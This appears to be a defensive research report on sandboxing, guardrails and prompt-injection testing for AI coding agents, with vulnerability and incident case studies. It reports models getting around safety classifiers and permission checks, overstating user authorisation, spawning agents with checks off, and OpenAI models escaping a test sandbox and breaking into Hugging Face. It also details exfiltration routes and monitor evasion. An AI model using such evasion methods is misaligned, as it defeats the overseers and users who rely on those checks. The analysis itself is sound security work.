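In July, Red Hat (2026) published a trial of OpenShell itself. Red Hat ran the same coding agent in three Kubernetes pods. One used OpenShell on ordinary containers, one used a Kata virtual machine without OpenShell, and one used OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine. It then tried two attacks on each pod.

One attack simulated a successful prompt injection. The tester directly ran the command that a deceived agent would have run, which sent the process's environment variables, where API keys are often stored, to an attacker's server. Skipping the model was reasonable because the test was meant to show what happens after the model has failed.

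The other attack used a known Linux kernel flaw that lets an unprivileged process alter the kernel's cached copy of a file it has permission only to read. Containers that start from the same image share these cached copies. The tester altered a harmless marker file, then started a fresh container on the same machine and checked whether the change appeared there.

| Attack | Kata Containers only | OpenShell only | Both |
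|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to a server not on the list | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploiting the kernel flaw | Contained | Change reached another container | Contained |

Red Hat labels the failure in the lower row "host compromised", although the change it observed was in another container. The attack made that change through the host's kernel. An attacker could use the same flaw to alter programs that other containers run.

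All of OpenShell's protections were active during that attack. Although the trial was small, one successful attack is enough to contradict NVIDIA's claim that container escapes cannot bypass Landlock and seccomp. Landlock correctly let the process read a file it was allowed to read, but the kernel flaw then turned that read access into write access.

Red Hat also warned that a kernel exploit could corrupt OpenShell's proxy and supervisor, since they shared a kernel with the agent in the version it tested. NVIDIA has since moved the supervisor out of the agent's container, but that probably would not have changed the result, because the attack did not need to touch the supervisor. A patched kernel would have changed the result, but operators can't patch unreported flaws, and this one had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it.

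The successes in the table support much weaker conclusions than the failure does. Red Hat tested only two attacks, each aimed at a gap in one of the two products, and reports a single outcome for each combination. The secrets leaked from the Kata pod partly because nothing filtered its outbound traffic. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* begins with Kubernetes network rules that deny all connections by default, and such rules would probably have stopped this leak without OpenShell. The OpenShell policy allowed connections only to the server that ran the model. Most coding agents need to reach more destinations, and Red Hat did not test whether secrets could leave through a permitted one.

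The trial also did not test whether a virtual machine can contain an attacker who has taken over its guest kernel, which is the main reason to use one. This particular exploit failed before that point because the way Kata shares files with the guest gave it nothing to act on. Red Hat argues that the hardware boundary would have contained a successful exploit too, which is plausible but is based on the design, not on this experiment. In the pod with both layers, an attacker who controlled the guest kernel might also have been able to disable OpenShell's proxy and send out secrets, including the API keys, even though the host would have remained safe.

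Red Hat had a commercial interest in finding that customers need both products. It sells the version of Kata Containers used in the trial and helps maintain OpenShell, which it has since begun shipping as a preview in OpenShift AI 3.5. However, it published the deployment files and test scripts, so anyone with a suitable cluster can repeat the trial or add the missing cases.

### What an agent can learn without escaping

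An agent can learn a good deal about the people who run a sandbox without escaping it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers placed OpenClaw in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, the agent could reach only language models outside the sandbox, through internal proxies.

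OpenClaw identified AISI by name from domain names in the network configuration and certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings, and the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. It used its own configuration files to reconstruct how AISI routes and authenticates requests to models. One request to a service it was allowed to use returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which it used to build an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

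The agent didn't need to escape the sandbox to learn any of this, because all of these facts were already within its reach. In the bug-report task, the guarantee that the agent cannot connect to any other host can hold even when the agent knows whose agent it is. An operator who wants to prevent the agent from knowing this has to remove the information before the agent starts and limit what the permitted services return. For example, an agent that needs one model doesn't need to be able to list the names of a thousand.

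AISI's researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found another way to recover the information they had tried to remove. At one point they added a proxy to hide AISI's internal addresses, but the agent bypassed it and identified AISI from another source. The proxy therefore did not meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked.

The experiment involved one agent on one platform, with explicit instructions to investigate, so it shows what an agent can find out but not how often agents go looking. The information becomes more dangerous once the agent has some outside access, as most useful agents do, because a prompt injection or the agent's own reasoning could lead it to include an employee's name or details of the internal network in a request to an outside service. OpenClaw also correctly concluded that it was in a test, which worries AISI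 as an evaluator because an agent that knows this may behave differently from one in normal use. Removing more detail may not solve that problem, since an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test.

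## Controlled tests of guardrails

In the bug-report task, neither the sandbox nor the network policy stopped the comment that leaked private code. A guardrail might have caught it, because guardrails can classify text and actions by their meaning. This also makes guardrails hard to test, since the result depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries and for how long.

### How a guardrail decides

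Some guardrails classify the text that enters or leaves the model. Others use a language model to judge each proposed action, apply fixed rules to a tool's arguments, or ask a person. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts, combines several of these methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to a tool call:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and anything the user has specifically permitted. Auto mode ignores user rules so broad that they would permit any code.
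2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review them through version control.
3. A language model judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It makes a quick first pass, with instructions to lean towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that this pass flags.
4. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user.
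5. After an action has run, an input classifier scans the output for injected instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to what the agent reads.

The judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. An instruction hidden in a bug report therefore never reaches the judging model directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. But the judging model often lacks the information to determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a particular job that the user never named, the judging model has no way to check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

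Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the judging model now has rules about confidential data and checks whether a code upload's destination is public. In the bug-report task, the model might detect that the agent has read a private repository and is about to quote code in public. It might also miss this, and testing is the only way to find out how often.

Fixed rules are more predictable. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guardrail that rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form and then checks them against 170 rules. It can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it for review, and an optional language model helps with unclear cases. If that model is unreachable, the guardrail sends the action for review instead of allowing it by default.

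### What the tests measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It can refer to single attempts or to scenarios in which the attacker may try many times, and the two can differ greatly. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which vary too much with the number of attempts, the safeguards and the environment for a single rate to mean much. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

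A guardrail that judges actions has a miss rate (or false negative rate), which is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one usually raises the other. Auto mode's quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The longer reasoning cut this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on a set of real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%.

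That trade is reasonable because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the quick pass alone would stop about nine of them, along with some 850 harmless actions. The full process would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. Many users would switch off a guardrail that raised 850 false alarms.

Task success under defence is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes with the guardrail on. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without this figure, because a guardrail can stop every attack by blocking everything.

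### AgentDojo and other fixed attack sets

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi used for agents on seL4, tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office applications. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it also followed a planted instruction. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

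A fixed set of attacks is cheap to run and makes it easy to compare models, but it becomes outdated. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks no longer succeeded against the leading models.

*LivePI* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives agents access to tools such as cryptocurrency wallets, firewall controls and email accounts. Adding seven custom rules to a guardrail's presets cut the attack success rate to 0%, but the researchers wrote those rules to cover the risks of the environment they were testing. The guardrail rarely interfered with 123 ordinary OpenClaw tasks, though the researchers caution that the custom rules don't cover many of the tools those tasks use. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much the rules would interfere with ordinary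 work in an environment where they applied more often.

AgentTrust's results have a similar weakness. It gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios, but Yang acknowledges that its rules had been patched before that run, so the scenarios were not a fresh test.

A guardrail's results on one fixed test set often don't carry over to another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, compared existing guardrails by F1 score (maximum 1), which combines the share of unsafe cases a guardrail detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. One guardrail, ShieldAgent, scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another. The gap is large enough to take seriously even though the researchers were promoting a competing system.

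The deeper problem is that a fixed set of attacks predates the defence, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), fixed attacks breached undefended agents in only a small minority of scenarios, but the agents became increasingly vulnerable once the attacks adapted. An agent with a guardrail may therefore do well against fixed attacks even if the guardrail adds no protection.

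### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), an influential paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. It tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

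"The Attacker Moves Second" assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Its automated attacks ran in a loop that proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next candidates. The loop used gradient methods, reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model, whichever seemed most promising for each defence. The study also included a contest with more than 500 human participants.

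| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% for all three |
| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate classifier | 71% |
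| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2%, and the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against these defenses, and against several classifiers combined. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business text, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have flagged much legitimate text.

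Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded, not the chance that a single attempt works. The percentages come from several benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, and most of the models are now old. The search also used each classifier's confidence score, which an outside attacker may not be able to see. But anyone can download an open-source classifier and run it to get the same scores.

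The finding that has held up best is that low success rates on fixed attacks did not predict resistance to adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show a defence is broken but cannot prove it robust, so a test's value depends on how hard the testers tried. On a subset of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

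### Adaptive attacks on late-2026 models

Models have become much harder to deceive since then. In a contest that Dziemian (2026) described in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model was immune. By the autumn, attacks reused from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls the model Anthropic's most robust so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

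In November, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this progress would hold against a stronger attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to get an agent to make a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and looked at each other's best attempts. They could try up to 320 injections per scenario.

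| Model under attack | Resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

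Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in a third of the scenarios when a stronger attacker had about twice as many tries, although the model had appeared immune after 150 tries by the weaker attacker. Test results should therefore include the date and a description of the attacker, and operators should expect them to get worse as attacking models improve.

The harmless goals probably make the models look weaker than they would be against serious attacks, because a model that agrees to record a blood pressure might still refuse to send out passwords. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. They also point out that an attacker can combine harmless-looking steps to cause harm.

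They turned off all defences outside the Gemini models, so the table covers only the models themselves. In a smaller experiment, they left Google's external defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A version of their attack that used GLM-5.3 succeeded in six scenarios within 25 tries, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two. They did not report how a current model with its guardrails on fares against their strongest attacker, which is what an operator would most want to know.

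In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test.

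The same evaluation gives better evidence about the guardrail in OpenAI's Codex, because the model tested there, GPT-5.6 Sol, was easier to deceive. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI released a new version of that review before Anthropic published the figures.

### Rule-based defences under adaptive attack

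Persuasive text has less effect on a fixed rule than on a model, so rule-based guardrails might resist adaptive attackers better. Narisetty and colleagues tested this with Progent, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against rules. The checks are deterministic, but a language model writes the rules for each task and can expand what they allow as the agent works.

The researchers attacked the model that writes the rules. They wrote an injection that presented the malicious action as a routine step that had already been approved, hoping the model would add it to the permitted actions. They ran the test three times on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules.

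| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test was narrow. The attack was a single hand-written template that did not improve in response to failures, unlike the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. It may also have been weak, since its softer wording, meant to look harmless to the rule-writing model, probably made the agent less likely to follow it. The office tasks could not show any benefit from Progent because the agent ignored the injections there even without it. The three runs used identical tasks, so their close agreement shows only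 that the result is repeatable on those tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues did not try an attack that uses only permitted tools, which is the obvious way around a rule-based defence. The attacks that seL4 failed to stop in Alhindi's experiment worked this way. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the agent also completed far fewer of its tasks with Progent, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

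*Only What You've Signed up For* gives some further support for fixed rules. It describes CoDA, an agent design that, like CaMeL, enforces a policy fixed before the agent encounters an injection. CoDA kept attack success at 0% under adaptive attack. When a language model selected the policy instead, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios. A guardrail that prompted a model to recognise injections failed in some scenarios in three of the four task groups. The evidence so far favours rules that no model can rewrite during the task, although nobody has yet attacked them as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked classifiers.

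### Miss rates of a deployed classifier

Auto mode is the best-documented guardrail in wide use. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic has published its miss rate on several sets of dangerous actions:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by agents at Anthropic that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
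| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not stated | 12% before improvements, 7% after |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real work. But with only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it misses any that nobody noticed.

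In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judging model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. Better detection of dangerous commands won't solve this problem, because the errors come from misjudging what the user meant.

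Miss rates also depend on the test set. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, the study of three products described earlier, every automatic checker wrongly approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions. Those cases were probably harder than the ones in Anthropic's sets, because few of them contained an explicit prohibition. An operator can't tell which miss rate to expect without knowing which kind of case its agents will produce.

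### How carefully people approve

People have often judged automatic guardrails against human approval. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, so they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

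An experiment provides more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

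The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, so 13.6% is probably too low for a developer protecting a production database. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because they were the same for everyone in the study.

Many users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. So a stack that lists human approval as a control may not have it in practice.

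Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the comparison doesn't show how many sessions of each kind went unflagged.

### What a test without failures can support

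If a guardrail stops all 300 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, the 95% upper confidence bound. With a failure rate of p and independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For other test sizes with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An organisation whose agents meet 1,000 comparable attacks a day could therefore have up to about 10 failures a day on average without contradicting the test.

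Even a guardrail that misses only 0.1% of attacks has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 1,000 attacks. To show with 95% confidence that failures will average less than one a year at 1,000 attacks a day, a tester would need about 1.1 million trials without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) for software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target might be one failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. They showed that someone who has seen a program run for a certain time without failing, and has no other evidence, should give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failing. They concluded that the available methods could not usually demonstrate such high reliability, even for systems that might have it.

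Those calculations assume that future use resembles the test. This is roughly true for an agent's own mistakes, at least until the model or its work changes, but false for an adaptive attacker, who chooses inputs that are likely to get through. An attacker who finds one that works can reuse it or put it where many agents will read it, such as the documentation of a popular package. The organisation might then have no failures for months and hundreds in one day. The 1% bound does not cover such attacks, because the test did not sample from the inputs an attacker would send.

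Repeated attempts on the same target are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some scenarios were evidently much easier to attack than others, so an operator may learn little about its own deployment from the average rate.

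This also affects how to interpret the 720 failed attempts from Trajectory Labs, which came from only 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the attacks' success rate would be about 0.4%. If repeated attempts on a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test amounts to only about 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4%. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

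Two guardrails that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but guardrails often fail on the same cases. In the study of testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that auto mode missed. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What an imperfect guardrail is good for

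Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers a useful but limited component, since they stop unsophisticated attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Google likewise argues that its layers of defence push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or take more resources.

The safeguards on Opus 4.6 made attacks take somewhat more effort, but attackers with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. How much the extra effort deters attackers depends on where they make their attempts. Two hundred failed injections against a live agent would show up in its logs. But an attacker who can rent the same model and install the same framework and guardrail can test injections in private and send only one that works.

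Guardrails can be trusted more against accidents, because an agent that misreads a request isn't looking for weaknesses in them. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Another tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers. Auto mode stopped both. A guardrail that misses 17% of such actions is still worth having because it prevents most of the damage.

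Capable agents sometimes work around guardrails, however. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and that this behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still be up to 100 cases in a million completions. A guardrail's miss rate on ordinary mistakes would not predict how many of these cases it stops.

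For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. Because the testers' attention fell so quickly, those reviews will probably work better if the stack rarely requires them.

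## Vulnerability reports and incidents

Controlled tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Flaws in shipped products, and incidents in which agents reached systems they should not have reached, reveal failures that the designers did not anticipate. The 22 cases described here, most of them from 2026, have four causes:

- Isolation mechanism: the sandbox or its network filter did not enforce what it was supposed to enforce.
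- Configuration: the mechanism worked, but somebody's settings left a gap.
- Trusted component outside the sandbox: a program with more authority than the agent acted on something the agent wrote or sent.
- Permitted channel: the agent used only commands or connections that the policy allowed.

### Project files that other programs run

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), of the security firm Pillar, describe in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* seven ways past the sandboxes of four coding products: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In most of the seven, the agent did only what its sandbox allowed. It wrote a file in the project folder, and a program outside the sandbox later ran something because of that file.

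Some attacks work because developers' tools look for instructions in project folders. An editor may search the folder for a Python interpreter to use, tasks to run, or commands to start when certain events occur. Three of the findings in Cursor and one in Antigravity involved files like these. The tools trust such files because, until recently, a person usually wrote and reviewed them, but an agent that has read a malicious bug report can write them too.

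In a fifth finding, agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could contact Docker's background service on the developer's machine. That service has far more authority than the agents and could do things for them that the sandbox prohibited. In the other two cases, the product's own rules were too loose. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS blocked only the items on an incomplete list of known dangers. Codex treated a Git command as safe because of its name, although some arguments let it do much more than read files.

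Pillar sells software that monitors how agents hand files to other programs, so it has an interest in showing that such handovers are dangerous. But the vendors fixed five of the seven problems, and OpenAI rated the Codex flaw high-severity and paid a bounty for it, which is good evidence that the findings were real.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, that Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project only to review it could therefore end up running the stranger's commands. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading those settings.

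These cases show the limits of file rules. OpenShell lets an agent write only to its working directory and the temporary folder, but an operator who opens that directory in an ordinary editor on the host could recreate the problem. The monitor would have checked every write correctly, but the harmful action would take place in a program it does not cover.

### Data that leaves through approved services

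Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the firm PromptArmor with showing in January that an attacker could use this domain to steal files. Hidden instructions in a document led the agent to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

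A credential broker that kept the user's token away from the agent would not have prevented this leak, because the attacker supplied a different token. Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's domain only if they carry the token issued for that session. The company also now regards each entry in a list of approved domains as permission to use every function that the domain offers.

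In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported an indirect leak in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* calls the service's network filter "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration". AIR found that an agent could misuse the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server contact an unapproved one, passing data out without the sandbox itself ever connecting to the unapproved server. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reports that AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and that Vercel had told AIR it needed time to work out a patch.

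Only weeks before, Vercel had invited attacks on the same product in a public contest that ran from 18 August to 1 September and offered up to $1 million (Vercel, 2026). The Stack reports that the contest covered escapes to the host and ways to defeat the firewall. AIR described the flaw it reported as apparently longstanding, so it was probably there during the contest, and it was still unpatched six weeks later. A contest like this is a good way to find flaws, but some can remain after it ends.

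Researchers have also extracted OpenClaw's data from NVIDIA's sandbox. Pearl (2026) tested the NemoClaw and OpenShell stack in April and concluded in *Thinking Outside The Box* that putting an agent in a locked-down container does not neutralise attacks aimed at the model. Pearl argues from what any useful agent needs, so the data probably left through a connection that the policy allowed.

### Flaws in the sandboxes and their defaults

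NemoClaw can run OpenClaw with a language model on the developer's own machine, served by a program called Ollama. The sandboxed agent has to reach Ollama from inside a container, so NemoClaw made Ollama accept connections from every network the machine was on. Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, found that this setting also switched off one of Ollama's defences against malicious websites. Ollama also requires no password, so an attacker's web page, if the developer visited it, could take control of the model server and add a hidden instruction to everything the agent sent to the model from then on. Other devices on the local network could reach the server directly, although NemoClaw displayed a message during installation suggesting that only the local machine could.

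NVIDIA patched the NemoClaw flaw on 25 August. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), the company rated the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and listed versions up to 0.0.25 as affected.

The attack left OpenShell's sandbox intact because the model server was outside it. The network guarantee from the first section would still have held, since it assumes that an attacker controls every command the agent runs. But the attack removed any protection that relied on the model's judgement, and everything the agent was allowed to change, such as the source code it was writing, was no longer safe.

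CERT.hr published notices of flaws in OpenShell itself on the same day. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes an escape from the sandbox, with a severity score of 9.9. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) gives the same score to a flaw in the interface that creates sandboxes, which checked its input against an incomplete list of prohibited values. Antigravity's list of known dangers had failed in much the same way. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) describes a way to bypass OpenShell's rules for web requests, with a score of 8.5. An operator who had switched those rules from "audit" to "enforce" would still have had less protection than the policy file suggested.

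All three scores are for attacks that require only low privileges. NVIDIA's claim that an agent cannot override OpenShell's constraints "even if compromised" was therefore probably false for the affected releases. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists versions up to 0.0.33 as vulnerable to the escape, so the current 0.1.x line is not affected. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) tells administrators to install the updates.

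Two other network filters had gaps that a simple coverage test could have revealed. Anthropic's sandbox runtime enforced no network limits if the operator had not listed any allowed domains, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025). Operators who left the list empty to block all traffic may therefore have had no protection until Anthropic released a patch. Docker Sandboxes applied its list of allowed destinations to web traffic but not to host name look-ups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). A look-up can carry data out of the sandbox because it sends text to an outside server. OpenShell 0.1.x intercepts look-ups as well as connections.

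### Disagreements over what counts as a vulnerability

The security company Armadin examined Claude Cowork on Windows, where a service on the host passes commands to a virtual machine. The service accepted commands only from programs that Anthropic had signed, but Armadin got its own code to run inside a signed program. The service then failed to check some of that code's requests, so Armadin gained full control of the virtual machine and removed its network restrictions.

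Anthropic replied that Armadin's attack on Claude Cowork did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Anthropic has a good case, because Cowork's virtual machine exists to protect the host from the agent, and the attack started on the host. Someone who can run programs as the user can generally read the user's files without using Cowork.

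Anthropic acknowledges that Cowork's virtual machine keeps out companies' security-monitoring software as well as confining the agent. An intruder who controls the machine can therefore work in a place this software cannot inspect, with unrestricted network access. Anthropic answered the question of whether a hijacked agent can attack the computer, but Armadin's finding still matters to companies worried about malware already on their computers.

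Anthropic's argument does not apply to SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork for macOS by researchers at Accomplish AI. They connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, and the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel gave the agent root rights inside the virtual machine, and from there it could reach anything the logged-in user could. Anthropic describes a design in which only the folder the user selects and one settings folder are visible from inside, but the virtual machine evidently had access to much more. The agent got out through files that the Mac shared with the virtual machine, so SharedRoot is not evidence that the hypervisor failed.

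Anthropic closed this report as "informative" and did not issue a specific fix. Techzine reports that Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which removes the problem for most new sessions. TechRadar advises people who still run it locally to tighten their settings. Accomplish AI estimates that about half a million people had been using the vulnerable setup.

Google praised both of Pillar's reports on Antigravity for their "exceptional quality" but downgraded them because it considered the vulnerabilities difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that deceiving a user is not very difficult. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a routine-looking prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address,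 and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Coding agents also regularly read text written by strangers, so hidden instructions may reach them without anyone deceiving the user.

Cursor's developers and OpenAI treated similar findings as vulnerabilities and fixed them. The number of published vulnerabilities in a product therefore depends partly on which attackers the vendor has agreed to defend against, so a difference between two vendors' counts may reflect a difference in their policies.

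### Models that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI confirms in its technical report that they circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The environment allowed network access only to install software packages through an internal proxy. SecurityBrief reports that the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy to get wider access for solving the benchmark. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The proxy was JFrog's Artifactory, and JFrog has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026).

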